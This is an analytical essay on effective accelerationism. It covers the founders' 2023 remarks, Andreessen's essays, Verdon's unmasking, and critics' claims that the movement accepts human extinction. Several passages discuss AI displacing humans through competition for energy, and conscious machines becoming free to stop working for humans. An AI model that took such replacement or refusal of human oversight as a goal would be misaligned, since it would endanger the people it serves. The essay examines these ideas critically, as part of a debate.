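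The founders' case for variety might give humans a stronger claim to a place. They supported it with Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, under which a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. The average rises because the fitter types multiply and the others become a smaller share. If machines turned out to be much better at capturing energy, humans would add to the variance as the less fit type, and their share would shrink. Verdon later gave a more promising version on the podcast Manifold, where he said that people who suppress variance also suppress exploration, and that free markets have "many walkers in the landscape of ideas". Humans might keep having ideas that no machine would have, which would justify keeping some humans for as long as their ideas were worth the resources needed to support them.

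Prisco, president of the Italian Transhumanist Association, wanted "e/acc with a human face". He argued that humans are part of the universe, so human will is part of the universe's will, and the universe cannot be completely indifferent to what people hope for. But the dodo was also part of the universe and still went extinct, so being part of it does not guarantee a species' survival. Prisco also put "our cosmic destiny and duty" ahead of other things. He expected AI to leave biological humans behind but take copies of human minds with it. This is a hope for merger, and he did not derive it from thermodynamics.

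### Eight billion people on the Kardashev scale

A calculation shows how little humans would count if capturing energy were the goal. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed to classify civilizations by the power they use. The Notes do not mention his scale, but it is a natural measure of what they recommend. In its usual modern form, a civilization's score is

K = (log10 P − 6)/10

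where P is the power it uses in watts. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts, which gives a score of about 0.73. A civilization that captured the whole output of the Sun, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, would score about 2.06. Because the scale is logarithmic, each additional point requires ten billion times more power.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use 8 × 10^11 watts, or about 2 × 10^-15 of the Sun's output. If a solar-scale civilization lost all its humans and machines took over their share of the power, P and K would stay the same. If that power went to waste instead, K would fall by about 9 × 10^-17.

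A generous estimate of the power each person needs, including homes, hospitals and transport as well as the body, is 10,000 watts. At that rate, humanity would use only about two parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output.

Anyone who ranked futures by this score would be very nearly indifferent to whether humans were in them, but not hostile to humans. That is somewhat reassuring, because keeping everyone alive would require giving up very little. The equivalent share of the world economy, two parts in ten trillion of somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, is a little over $20. A civilization that cared even slightly about humans would make that sacrifice, but its concern would have to come from something other than the score.

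### Competition at the margin

Humans could still disappear without anyone wishing them harm or deciding to get rid of them, because competitors usually divide up one field or power station at a time rather than the whole output of the Sun. A square kilometre of good farmland can feed about a thousand people, whose bodies run on 100,000 watts in total. Covered with solar panels, the same land might supply ten million watts to machines. By the standard of energy captured, panels are a far better use of that field and of the next one, though each exchange is trivial on the Kardashev scale.

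A small advantage in growth is enough for one population to displace another if it lasts. Perunov and colleagues describe two nearly identical microbes in a flask, one of which copies itself slightly faster, and they expect the descendants of the faster one to take over. If the faster strain grows by an extra 1 per cent in each generation, it outnumbers the other by about 20,000 to one after a thousand generations. This can happen without any attack on the slower strain, because the flask holds limited food and the faster strain takes most of it.

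Besides their 100 watts, people need a planet with air, crops and a tolerable temperature, so a civilization that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight. The gap would let through about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, less than a billionth of the Sun's output. In the comparison with the world economy, this raises the human share from a little over $20 to roughly $50,000 a year. That is still a tiny share, but someone would have to keep giving up the energy every year, while competitors who did not would grow a little faster.

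Humans might pay for Earth's sunlight themselves. If they owned even a minute share of the machine economy, their income from it would cover the price many times over, and they could outbid anyone who wanted the sunlight for solar panels. This is probably the best answer for someone who favors both markets and people. But it works only if the machines, or whoever controls them, continue to respect human property after humans can no longer defend it, and no law of thermodynamics requires that. A law reserving Earth for people would protect them without requiring them to outbid anyone, but it would be a top-down restriction on competition, and the founders had argued at length against such restrictions.

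## How founders and allies spoke in 2023 before the unmasking

The live sessions in which e/acc began drew five or ten listeners, and twenty at most, as Bayeslord remembered them. By the time Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Verdon, the account had about 67,000 Twitter followers, according to Santiago Cortés. In between, in March 2023, the founders took part in three long conversations within ten days. In the last one, Beff said that he wanted AI to work for humans. Forbes published his name more than eight months later, so the unmasking cannot be why he started talking this way.

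### Andreessen's questions on 3 March

When Marc Andreessen joined the founders for a live session on 3 March, he asked who would win if large companies locked down their AI models and renegades tried to free them, and what might turn the dispute over AI violent. Nobody in the session asked outright whether humans would survive.

He had a personal interest in the second question. As a well-known young technologist in the 1990s, he had been an obvious target for the Unabomber, and he said he had not opened his own post since. He feared that someone who literally believed the world was ending would do anything to stop it. Beff hoped that doomers would not end up hunting down AI researchers. Bayeslord said there was no reason for violence, since acceleration was already happening and was "baked into how the universe operates", and then disavowed "any and all physical violence in the name of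 e/acc".

The only killing they worried about that evening was that people who fear AI might kill those who build it. They discussed AI killing people mainly as a publicity problem. Amjad said that e/acc needed a catchy answer to the idea of AGI killing everyone and didn't have one. Bayeslord fully agreed, according to diyhpl.us, and thought that familiarity would do a lot to reassure people. In Bayeslord's view, ordinary Americans saw ChatGPT as help with tedious writing and would grow attached to its comforts. That may well be right, but people can grow attached to things that harm them, as they did to cigarettes.

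The guests spoke most warmly about human welfare. A speaker called Anton said that most human beings had lived in misery, with starvation and death in childbirth, and that most people in the session were alive because of technology. Amjad wanted "more possibility for the human race as a whole". Both men preferred a future that was good for humans and predicted that faster technology would bring it about.

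Beff talked more about understanding the universe and reaching other planets, but his picture of the near future included people. He expected companies to train models on their own data until each company became a superintelligence made up of many specialists, in which "each person is kind of an LLM trained on subsets of data". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) He predicted that people would coexist with AI as useful components, but didn't say what would happen to them if the AI components learned to do their jobs.

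### The Neanderthal question

On 11 March, the podcast Moment of Zen released a debate of more than two hours between the founders and Nathan Labenz, an AI entrepreneur, joined by Erik Torenberg and Dan Romero. The chapter list for *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023) includes a few minutes on transhumanism, followed by a chapter called "Equanimity amidst the singularity". An entry two hours in reads, "Are we in the same position as neanderthals, before humans?"

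This question reverses the founders' argument about evolutionary forks, because humans have to imagine themselves as the branch that ended. Someone who accepted replacement could answer yes and add that the world is better for having had Shakespeare in it. A believer in merger could point out that most people alive today carry a little Neanderthal DNA, though few Neanderthals would have considered that survival. Someone else could answer no because we design AI, whereas Neanderthals did not design modern humans, but that answer rests on a prediction that the designers will stay in control.

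The list includes the question but not the replies, and the word "equanimity" is ambiguous, since a person can be calm because he expects to live or because he doesn't mind dying. But the question does show that the founders had faced the possibility of replacement, in plain terms, by March 2023, so if they said little about it afterwards, it was not because nobody had raised it.

A day after the podcast's release, Bayeslord cited it as one of many places where the founders had made clear that there was "nothing wrong with doing alignment work". The Moment of Zen debate reached a modest audience by later standards. A saved copy of its YouTube page shows 12,402 views.

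### What Grimes asked for

The third conversation was a live session on 12 March with the musician Grimes, who has children with Elon Musk. She was friendly to the founders but thought their tweets were frightening people. Strangers and acquaintances kept asking her to do something about AI, and some had sent her a recent e/acc tweet. As she remembered it, the tweet presented the future as a choice between acceleration and Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. She warned the founders that they might create an "e/acc death cult" by telling people that the only way to oppose doomerism was to rush ahead without understanding the machines.

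She also addressed the choice between humans and intelligence more directly than anyone else that month. Until she had children, she said, she had thought it didn't matter if people died, and part of her still felt that anything was fine "as long as there's consciousness". But now, she said in diyhpl.us' transcript *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), "I want to fight for humans." She added that many people did not know what was happening with AI and that none had consented to it.

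Grimes had once accepted a future without people, and she was now saying that she no longer did. Bayeslord replied "I agree", told a story about an Uber driver who had shaken hands and wished Bayeslord good luck "with your AI", and spoke of the responsibility to build technology well and consider its risks. The reply was sympathetic, but it addressed only responsibility, one of several points Grimes had made. Nobody asked whether Bayeslord would also put humans ahead of consciousness.

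Beff said more bluntly, "We're probably more pro-alignment than a lot of the doomers," explaining that as an engineer he wanted his machines to work. "We want AIs that work for humans," he added. He was objecting to a popular cartoon that shows a language model as a tentacled monster wearing a smiling mask, where the mask stands for the extra training that makes the model polite. He argued that the cartoon slandered humanity, because a model trained on what people have written is "a representation of us", so anyone who calls it a monster is calling humans monsters.

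AI's resemblance to us is less comforting than Beff made it sound. For most of history, the animals most dangerous to humans have been other humans, who want the same land and food. If AI systems resemble us, they may be dangerous to us in the same way. Beff's idea could also make replacement easier to accept, because someone who thinks of a language model as "humanity's inner consciousness", as he called it, might feel that humanity had survived as long as the model was still running.

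Bayeslord expressed more support for humans than either founder had in the Notes. Bayeslord contrasted e/acc with Eliezer Yudkowsky's message, which Bayeslord said left people no hope, and said that there was "a lot of capacity in humanity to overcome things". Bayeslord also wanted AI models to be predictable tools that "listen to us", and praised Anthropic for its interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model. These remarks express a preference for a future in which humans succeed and a belief that they can.

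### "If it's less useful, you assign less"

Near the end of the session, Grimes proposed slowing AI down a little and speeding up human intelligence instead, through better schools, genetic selection and devices that connect brains to computers. She thought these were less dangerous than setting "a god" free without any thought.

The answer she got is the most informative statement about humans that either founder made in 2023. The speaker agreed that human augmentation was "a massive opportunity" and encouraged her to work on it, but wanted to accelerate every path by which consciousness might spread to the stars. "e/acc is substrate agnostic," the speaker said. The speaker thought capitalism should determine how much to invest in each path, as in a portfolio of bets: "If it's less useful, you assign less."

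The transcriber attributed these lines to Beff, but they include the words "Beff, I've talked about this endlessly" (mistyped in the transcript), which may be a garbled version of "Beff and I". In that case, Bayeslord was speaking and shared Beff's 2022 view of the biological substrate.

Grimes had asked them to favour humans simply for being human. The founder offered to include improved humans among the investments, as long as they performed well enough. The founder did not predict that humans would turn out to be a bad investment, or wish for it. But under this rule, humans would get less if they did, and presumably nothing if they became useless. That comes close to accepting replacement, though the founder was talking about how to allocate investment and may not have been thinking about extinction.

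Both founders had offered reassurance within the previous hour or so, and they probably saw no conflict between that and the remark about substrates. When Bayeslord talked about tools that listen, he meant "these models", the chatbots of early 2023, while the remark about substrates concerned the spread of consciousness among the stars. A person can want today's software to obey its users and have no opinion about who should own the galaxy in ten thousand years. We can therefore infer little about the founders' long-run views from their promise of AI that works for humans.

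The promise is also hard for the founders to keep. On 3 March, Amjad had argued that general intelligences might be moral beings, like people, and that it might be "fundamentally immoral" to make an AGI a prisoner or a slave. In the Notes, Beff and Bayeslord had predicted that highly intelligent machines would be conscious. If both claims are true, a sufficiently intelligent machine must be free to stop working for humans. That need not be bad for people, since employees who are free to quit rarely kill their employers, but the founders could then only hope that the machines would stay willing to work, not guarantee it.

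One of Bayeslord's last remarks shows how easily a transcript can make a founder sound worse than they were. Grimes had complained that evolution was a poor designer, since life on Earth had gone through six extinctions. Bayeslord began to reply that "any fluctuation away from the average growth is", then said, "I don't think this is bad. This is great." Grimes answered that she was never angry in a debate, which suggests that Bayeslord had broken off to say that the argument itself was great, though the words can be read as enthusiasm for mass extinction.

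### Whether the reassurance was sincere

A growing audience may have begun to soften the founders' language well before Verdon lost his anonymity. Nine days before their session with Grimes, Bayeslord agreed that e/acc needed a good answer to the fear of killer AI. Grimes then spent much of the session acting, in her words, as if she were their "PR manager", and told them to talk as though the whole world could hear them.

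However, Beff resisted her advice. "Now that it has traction, now we have to pull our punches?" he asked, and said he didn't know about that. He said the founders had chosen anonymous accounts so they could say what they believed without interference from an employer's public relations department. Bayeslord distinguished between wording a belief so that it spreads and choosing a belief because it spreads, and said the founders had done only the first.

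People can misjudge their own motives, but the founders' anonymity makes their March statements more credible than similar ones by a named chief executive with investors to please. The same is true of the remark about being substrate agnostic. The founders most likely meant both, and wanted AI to be useful to people without being firmly committed to humans inheriting the future.

Beff also had a reason to think that the question would not arise. He said that the physicists who wondered whether the first atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere "did the math," and he thought that the doomers had only strung together words about a plausible future that the laws of physics did not support. But the physicists calculated the behavior of a specific reaction and had an answer before the test. Beff offered no comparable calculation showing that advanced AI would leave humans alive, and he could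 not have derived one from the thermodynamic theory in the Notes.

### Andreessen's toaster

Andreessen made the case for humans at much greater length. On 6 June 2023, he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words, on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*).

In the essay, he called the development of AI a moral obligation "to ourselves, to our children, and to our future". Here "ourselves" can only mean people. He wrote that AI would make humans healthier, richer and better at everything that intelligence helps with, and that it would be "owned by people and controlled by people". He did not mention any successor to humanity, even to reject the idea.

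He rejected the idea that AI would kill everyone, calling it "a profound category error". He argued that living things fight for survival because billions of years of evolution have primed them to, while AI is mathematics and code and so wants nothing. He thought it no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

This argument holds only if things without desires can't kill people. The virus that causes Covid has no desires, and biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but it killed millions of people. It did so because variants that spread well became common.

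The founders had given Andreessen a reason to expect something similar of AI. On 3 March, with Andreessen present, Beff described an open market in AI models as an "evolutionary search algorithm" that would beat any central laboratory because it would try more variants. He also said attempts to control open models would fail because "this thing will keep mutating". If money and computing power go to some models and not others, the models that are good at attracting them will multiply, whether or not anyone intends it. Beff thought this competition would produce better AI faster. If he was right, Andreessen could not assume that AI would have no part in the survival of the fittest.

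The essay also addresses the fear that AI will "replace ALL human labor". Andreessen thought this would be wonderful. He predicted that productivity would soar, prices would fall almost to zero, and people would have so much spending power that entrepreneurs would invent new industries and hire again. In this scenario, AI replaces people as workers but they remain customers, which requires them to have something to spend.

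### Fifty billion people

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October, Andreessen (2023) borrowed the phrase "the techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, who saw people as the machine's slaves. Andreessen wrote instead that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is", that it "works for us", and that people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology".

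Andreessen's main economic argument is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary is still better off operating and letting the secretary type. He concluded that a free market guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology".

But comparative advantage does not determine how much the secretary earns. If a machine can do her day's work for ten cents of electricity, no employer has a reason to pay her more than ten cents. Andreessen would reply that ten cents will buy a great deal once machines make everything cheap. That is true of clothes and software, but less likely of farmland and energy, which machines would also need. His argument works only if people own a share of the machines or have some other income, but in the manifesto he rejects a universal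 basic income because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

He nevertheless clearly wanted more humans. He wrote that the ultimate payoff of abundance could be "a massive expansion" in the number of people, that the Earth could easily hold 50 billion or more, and that humans would settle other planets. He counted depopulation among the enemies. A galaxy full of brilliant machines and no humans would be a disaster by the manifesto's standard, though it would satisfy the aims of the 2022 Notes rather well.

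Following the economist Julian Simon, Andreessen called people "the ultimate resource" because more people have more ideas, which lead to more progress. That reason for wanting more people would no longer hold if machines had better ideas, but he also treated people's welfare as the purpose of progress.

This distinction matters for his energy plans. He wanted to raise everyone to the energy use of the rich countries and then multiply that by 1,000. An American uses roughly 10,000 watts, so each person would have ten million. For 50 billion people, that comes to 5 × 10^17 watts, about three times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, which would kill people if they used it all on this planet. Someone who wants the energy for people's sake would have to stop long before that point or move most of the energy use into space, while someone who only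 wants civilization to capture more energy could let the planet get too hot for people and keep the machines that can stand it.

Andreessen also cared about people now alive, whom the founders had barely mentioned in 2022. He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire in war, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". This is a serious argument, but it depends on his confidence that AI will not kill everyone. If getting advanced AI a year sooner saved ten million people but added a one in 800 chance of killing all eight billion, it would kill as many people on average as it saved. Andreessen named "existential risk" as one of the slogans of a "demoralization campaign" and did not estimate how large the risk was.

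Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", whose work readers should study "in lieu of detailed endnotes". @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first because the list is alphabetical and the @ sign sorts ahead of letters. The list also includes Nick Land, whose view of the machine Andreessen had just reversed, and John Galt, a character in a novel. So it shows that Andreessen admired the founders and wanted people to read them, but not that he shared their view of the human form. He professed "accelerationism" without the word "effective", and he wrote nothing about substrates or consciousness leaving biology.

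In 2023 the founders and Andreessen, their most important ally, agreed on nearly every policy they wanted, including open models, free markets and no special regulation of AI. But Andreessen wanted technology to serve people, while the founders wanted intelligence to grow and expected people to benefit along the way. Both goals lead to the same policies as long as AI remains a tool, which may be why nobody in the March session noticed a disagreement.

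Andreessen has maintained this position. In the undated a16z podcast *Marc Andreessen on AI Technology and the Future of Humanity*, he explains why he thinks AI will expand what humans can do rather than replace them. On 1 January 2026, his firm reposted Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) as *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, a conversation about the manifesto that first aired the month the manifesto was published.

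### Bayeslord after March 2023

Few later statements by Bayeslord are on record. Bayeslord's undated demand in The New Atlantis that people stop accusing e/acc of opposing alignment repeats what Bayeslord told Grimes in March. Bayeslord also wrote an essay for the online magazine Pirate Wires, "The Ethos of the Divine Age", and discussed the meaning of e/acc with the writer Nadia Asparouhova on the Moment of Zen episode *What does E/acc stand for?*. The episode's description mentions philosophy and the polarization of the technology industry, but not human survival.

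Bayeslord's best-documented position is from March 2023 and favoured alignment, interpretability and optimism about what humanity can overcome. It is friendlier to humans than the Notes Bayeslord had signed eight months earlier. But Bayeslord did not withdraw anything in the Notes, and may have held the friendlier view all along. Verdon's record is much fuller because he began giving long interviews under his own name after December 2023.

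## The unmasking of December 2023 and the Beff Jezos persona

On 1 December 2023, Forbes published "Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?", in which Emily Baker-White identified Guillaume Verdon as the person behind the account. After that, readers knew that his statements about humanity's future came from the head of an AI company. To work out what he had believed before then, they had to judge how much of the Beff Jezos persona was an act.

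### How Forbes identified him

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* records an interview from later that month. In it, Verdon said the journalists had matched Beff's voice in the live Twitter sessions that built the movement with his voice in talks he had given under his own name. He said they also searched his private Facebook account and his company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. He had kept his name, his company and his Twitter account separate. The filings presumably connected his name to the company, since American start-ups that raise money privately usually have to list their executives.

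The journalists then contacted his investors, who warned him that the story was coming. He recalled them saying that the reporters had "figured out everything", which suggests that some of the investors already knew he was Beff. He said he confirmed it himself because "they had me cornered".

Mike Solana, whose online magazine had published an essay by Bayeslord, was furious. He wrote in Pirate Wires (2023) the next day that Verdon had given Forbes an interview under "extreme emotional duress", and that he had obtained emails in which Baker-White and her editors justified the article as in the "public interest". Solana thought that justification was absurd for an account with 50,000 followers, a number Verdon also gave. The higher count of about 67,000 comes from articles written after the unmasking, which probably brought Verdon new followers.

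Forbes had a better justification for naming Verdon than his number of followers. As Beff Jezos, he campaigned against AI regulation while running an AI hardware company, which most of his readers didn't know. Verdon replied that anonymity had let him criticize powerful AI companies, and that "now they know where to apply pressure to silence me". Both points are fair, and both imply he would have to be more careful in future.

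### What he had at stake in Extropic

Three days after the article, Extropic (2023) announced that it had raised $14.1 million in seed funding. Verdon told Fridman that the company had not planned to announce the funding yet, but that the unmasking had forced it to.

Extropic was designing chips for generative AI, which produces text and images. Engineers normally spend a lot of energy suppressing the random electrical noise in a chip. But generative AI needs randomness because it samples from a range of likely answers, so Verdon proposed using the noise.

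A man who sells AI hardware benefits if governments don't regulate AI, so he has a reason to play down any danger to humans. He also has a reason not to tell customers and officials that he could accept machines replacing humans.

If Verdon began to speak more gently about humans that month, his investors probably did not demand it. They included Garry Tan, Chris Prucha and Amjad Masad, who was probably the Amjad of the March 2023 session, and all three had already shown some sympathy for e/acc. Extropic did not try to sound respectable either. Its announcement began as a "transmission from the future" and called the funding a milestone in "wielding the techno-capital machine".

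He still had to compete for money. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) listed Extropic among several start-ups trying alternatives to conventional AI chips. Another, Unconventional AI, had raised $475 million in its seed round, more than thirty times as much as Extropic had. Andreessen Horowitz was one of the round's two lead investors, although Andreessen had named Beff a patron saint.

What Verdon gave up to start the company is also evidence of his sincerity. He quit his job, sold his car, gave up his apartment, moved back in with his parents and bought about $100,000 worth of graphics processors. Few people do that for a joke, so he surely believed in faster AI. But someone who cared only about humans might also want to build more efficient chips, so his sacrifice doesn't show whether he would accept a future without humans.

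### An "instrumental character"

Verdon told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that Beff's intensity was "what gets algorithmically amplified", as Studio Dirt reported. He was under pressure at the time and had good reason to present Beff as an act. But he described himself in almost the same words in July 2026, when he told a friendly interviewer that people who met him found a "warm Canadian", so the pressure isn't enough reason to dismiss the description. Being gentle in person is still compatible with thinking that silicon minds are as good as ours.

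He had been open about designing a set of beliefs to spread. Roose quotes him telling a Twitter audience earlier in 2023 that he had thought, "let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes." He spoke to Fridman of engineering "high memetic fitness packets of information", by which he meant messages built so that people would pass them on.

In the same interview, Verdon gave several accounts of Beff that are hard to reconcile. He said he had opened the account because limits on what he could say at work had become limits on what he could think, which would make Beff more candid than Verdon. But he also said that he took his own thoughts and extrapolated them "to a bit more extreme", which would make Beff less reliable. Both could be true, since a person may speak more honestly outside work and also exaggerate more. Verdon also said that the founders used jokes to "sneak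 in deep truths", and that by the time Forbes found him he had begun to feel that he and the character were the same person.

Verdon gave his fullest explanation of the pseudonym in July 2026, when the documentary maker John Greer asked about it in the Manifold interview. He said Twitter's algorithm rewarded posts that people violently agreed or disagreed with, which pushed opinion on any subject to two extremes. In Silicon Valley, he said, only one extreme was occupied, by people afraid of AI. He decided, "I need to take the antipodal point to the current mode," meaning the opposite extreme, wherever his own opinions might lie between safety and unrestrained acceleration. For this he created an "instrumental character" whose manner was not his own. He added that it was not "kayfabe or LARP" (the pretence kept up by professional wrestlers, or live-action role-play).

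Verdon had talked about memetic warfare while he was still anonymous, so he did not invent this strategy afterwards to excuse himself. In December 2023 he told Fridman that the best balance between central control and decentralization is "always somewhere in the middle", and that he would probably be in favour of AI safety work if nobody were doing it. On how tightly to restrain AI, then, Beff was partly a counterweight, and Verdon's own view was milder. Beff's statements on that question show which direction Verdon wanted to push, but not what level of restraint he would accept.

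The explanation is hard to reconcile with Bayeslord's claim in March 2023 that the founders had never chosen a belief because it would spread. Taking a position because it is the opposite of an opponent's comes close to choosing it for that reason. Verdon may have been talking only about his style. He went on to complain that some people "attack that form" and that nobody reads long, nuanced tweets, whereas he could send a hundred short ones in a day. He didn't name any claim about humans that he had exaggerated.

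Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which Beff accused his rivals of building a god that looked like a human and boasted, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." The boast and the talk of a god were part of the persona. Verdon told Fridman that e/acc sometimes behaved like a cult for fun. But Beff was also claiming that a physical process produced us, that AI continues it, and that AI need not resemble us. He had already made all of these claims in the Notes, without jokes.

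### Whether the character wrote the Notes

In the same answer to Greer, Verdon called the Notes "a proper manifesto". He recalled having two weeks of holiday left before he founded Extropic and thinking, "let me try my hand at philosophy and write down my thoughts." He was describing his own thinking, not a part he was playing. He was also about to go into the AI business when he wrote the Notes, so he had a business interest in AI even while he was anonymous, though he could hardly advertise a company that he was keeping secret.

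Verdon has said that he was loud in tweets because the algorithm rewards it, and that he saved careful argument for longer formats. The algorithm therefore explains very little about the Notes, which are long and dry. Their sentence about the biological substrate comes after more than twenty points on energy, markets and control, which is a strange place to put a provocation. Its wording, "no particular allegiance", is also milder than someone trying to shock would have chosen.

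Beff's voice does come through in a short summary headed "in a nutshell". The Free Press quotes its slogans, including "You cannot stop the acceleration" and "You might as well embrace it". The Beff persona explains these slogans well, but they are not about what minds are made of.

Opposing the doomers would not have led Verdon to the substrate view either. They said that AI might kill everyone and that the world should slow down. The opposite position is that AI is safe and the world should hurry, which Andreessen argued at great length without giving up on humans. Many of the doomers also believed that a mind in silicon could matter as much as one in a brain, so Beff agreed with them on this point. Saying so hurt a movement that promoted optimism, because it gave critics their easiest charge.

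The view that Verdon was performing is more plausible for post-humanism, a label that Beff and Bayeslord applied by name only to Beff. If Beff was a character, post-humanism may have been part of the character, like the name. But they wrote the substrate sentence about e/acc as a whole, and Bayeslord, who Verdon says is a different person, also signed it. Verdon playing a character doesn't explain why Bayeslord agreed, unless Bayeslord was also performing.

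A more serious reason to doubt the sincere reading is that Verdon recommended second accounts to Fridman as a way to explore ideas that "aren't fully formed". He compared using one to writing an essay in which you take a position, as people do in debates. The Notes may have been both sincere and tentative. If so, he could have dropped the substrate view later without feeling he had anything to retract.

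However, Verdon does say when he has changed his mind. He told Greer that he had once supported "pure decentralization" but now thought some balance was important. He announced no such change about substrates, and earlier in the same interview he had called for a morality that doesn't depend on them. Four years after the Notes, he evidently did not regard that idea as belonging only to the Beff persona.

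### What each reading predicts

If Verdon meant what he wrote in the Notes, we would expect him to have kept making the same claims after December 2023 and to have changed mainly how he presented them. In a two-hour interview with a patient host, he would explain the substrate view, perhaps with better arguments. If asked whether humans should continue even if machines could supply more intelligence without them, he would avoid putting humans first.

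If he was performing, those two hours were his chance to stop, and people who are mistaken for a character they play usually correct the mistake. He no longer needed to shock people to get attention, and he had good commercial reasons to say that he had always put humans first and that Beff had exaggerated.

Softer language fits both readings. The name on a statement doesn't show which is right either, because Verdon never fully dropped the persona. Reason introduced him as Based Beff Jezos a year after Forbes had identified him, and observers of his 2024 debate with the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy saw him display two different manners.

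His statements against his own interest are much better evidence of what he believes. If the head of Extropic told a large audience that humans need not last in their present form, most likely he believed it, since neither Twitter's algorithm nor his company's needs would explain the statement. A promise to put humans first would be weaker evidence of the opposite view, because a sincere post-humanist trying to sell chips might make the same promise.

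## The charge that e/acc accepts human extinction, and the replies

Critics who say that e/acc accepts human extinction have made at least three different accusations. The harshest is that the founders want machines to replace humans. A milder one is that they would accept replacement if it brought more intelligence or consciousness into the universe. The mildest is that their principles give them no reason to object to replacement, whatever they feel about it. Each accusation needs its own evidence, because people whose principles give them no reason to object to an outcome may still try to prevent it.

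### Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky on Beff

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made the harshest accusation in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, published within a week of the Forbes article. He first condemned Forbes for identifying Verdon as Beff Jezos. Then, under the heading "Beff Jezos Advocates Actions He Thinks Would Probably Kill Everyone", he wrote that Beff supported things likely to kill all humans, had said outright that he was fine with that, and "believes that would be good, actually".

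He mentioned surveys in which perhaps 15 per cent of people with "e/acc" in their profiles endorsed such a position. He believed the rest wanted people to survive but had not properly thought it through.

His evidence about Beff is hard to assess. He showed tweets as images and paraphrased Beff's view, saying he was "rather confident Jezos would consider these statements accurate". One reader thought a tweet might imply "some trans-humanist position, not necessarily extinction".

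The heading also conflicts with what Verdon had said about the risk. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction and strongly opposes e/acc, quotes him in *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, published in Truthdig in late 2023. Verdon gave an existential catastrophe from advanced AI a "zero or near zero probability". He may have meant a catastrophe that ends all life, not just human life, since he wrote that e/acc aims to "minimize existential risk to life itself, as a whole". But in an interview that year he also dismissed "fictitious stories of how it will lead to our doom", and those stories are about humans dying. If he was sincere, he did not think his plans would probably kill everyone. Mowshowitz did, and he seems to have attributed his own forecast to Verdon.

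Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar mistake. According to Mowshowitz, he doubted that he and Verdon had much to debate, because they agreed about which actions would lead to which outcomes and disagreed about whether the outcome was terrible or good. But they also disagreed about what would happen, since Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to kill everyone by default and Verdon called that a fiction.

In a tweet reproduced in *Unpicking Extinction*, Yudkowsky offered a "model" of Beff's position, written as if Beff were speaking. In it, Beff does not care enough about Yudkowsky's prediction to disagree with it, and is "happy so long as entropy increases faster than it otherwise would". Because Yudkowsky wrote this in the first person, readers could easily mistake it for Beff's own admission.

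He invited a correction, temporarily unblocking Beff on Twitter and giving an example of an answer he would take seriously. Beff could say that he expected AI built to almost any design to care about other minds for their own sake, raise up any humans who asked for it and forbid slavery, and that he would back off if convinced this was false. The last condition makes it a good test, because a person who cares what happens to humans should be able to name something that would make him stop. A LessWrong user replied that, with some caveats, this was pretty much what they believed. The statements by Beff that his critics and defenders quoted include confident forecasts but no promise to back off.

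Yudkowsky wants the future to contain the kinds of things that humans value, and he expects nearly all AI designs to destroy them. His view does not depend on preserving biological humans, as *Unpicking Extinction* notes, and his objection to Beff was not that Beff would let minds leave biology. If having "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" were enough to show that someone wants extinction, the charge would apply to Yudkowsky too.

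### What Beff's defenders said about these readings

One commenter under Mowshowitz's post complained of "a great deal of incuriosity" about what Beff thought, and said Mowshowitz had spent too long on what Yudkowsky thought Beff thought. This is a fair criticism of the post, but Mowshowitz had wanted to hear from Beff. He reported that Beff had turned down a debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, even after Patel offered to stream it live without a moderator, and had earlier backed out of one with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He ended the post by asking Beff to state his views openly.

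The same commenter suspected that some of the hostility came from confusion over terms. The commenter would be happy to live as an uploaded mind, which Beff would call posthuman and many others would call transhuman. A reader who takes "posthuman" to mean "after the humans are dead" will see a wish for extinction in sentences that may be about uploading. Someone else replied that Beff used so much irony and jargon that his claims could be read in several ways. Because of this ambiguity, a single tweet is not enough to show that he accepts human extinction, but he has little reason to complain if people misunderstand him.

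A reader of *Unpicking Extinction* objected to the claim about entropy, writing, "This isn't what Beff believes at all." The reader compared entropy in e/acc to money in the novelist Ayn Rand's philosophy, Objectivism, where money is not good in itself but making a lot of it is a strong sign that you are on the right track.

This is a more plausible reading of Beff than Yudkowsky's, but the comparison is less reassuring about humans than it might seem. Money is a sign of success because a customer has handed it over, presumably for something the customer wanted. Entropy can rise without anyone wanting anything; a forest fire produces plenty of it. If entropy is only a sign, we still need to know what it is a sign of, and whether that includes people.

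### Torres and "pro-extinctionism"

Torres did not at first single out e/acc. In the late 2023 article, Torres called e/acc's quarrel with longtermism a family dispute. Longtermism, which is influential within EA, is the view that we should give great weight to people who might live in the far future. Torres wrote that if ideologies were places on a map five feet wide, the two would be about an inch apart. Supporters of both want an enormous, conscious civilization spread across space. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord has written that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy".

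A defender of Beff reached nearly the same conclusion from the opposite side, quoting an acquaintance who called the whole argument "transhumanist infighting". If they are right, the doomers cannot show that e/acc is uniquely dangerous just by pointing to its indifference to biology.

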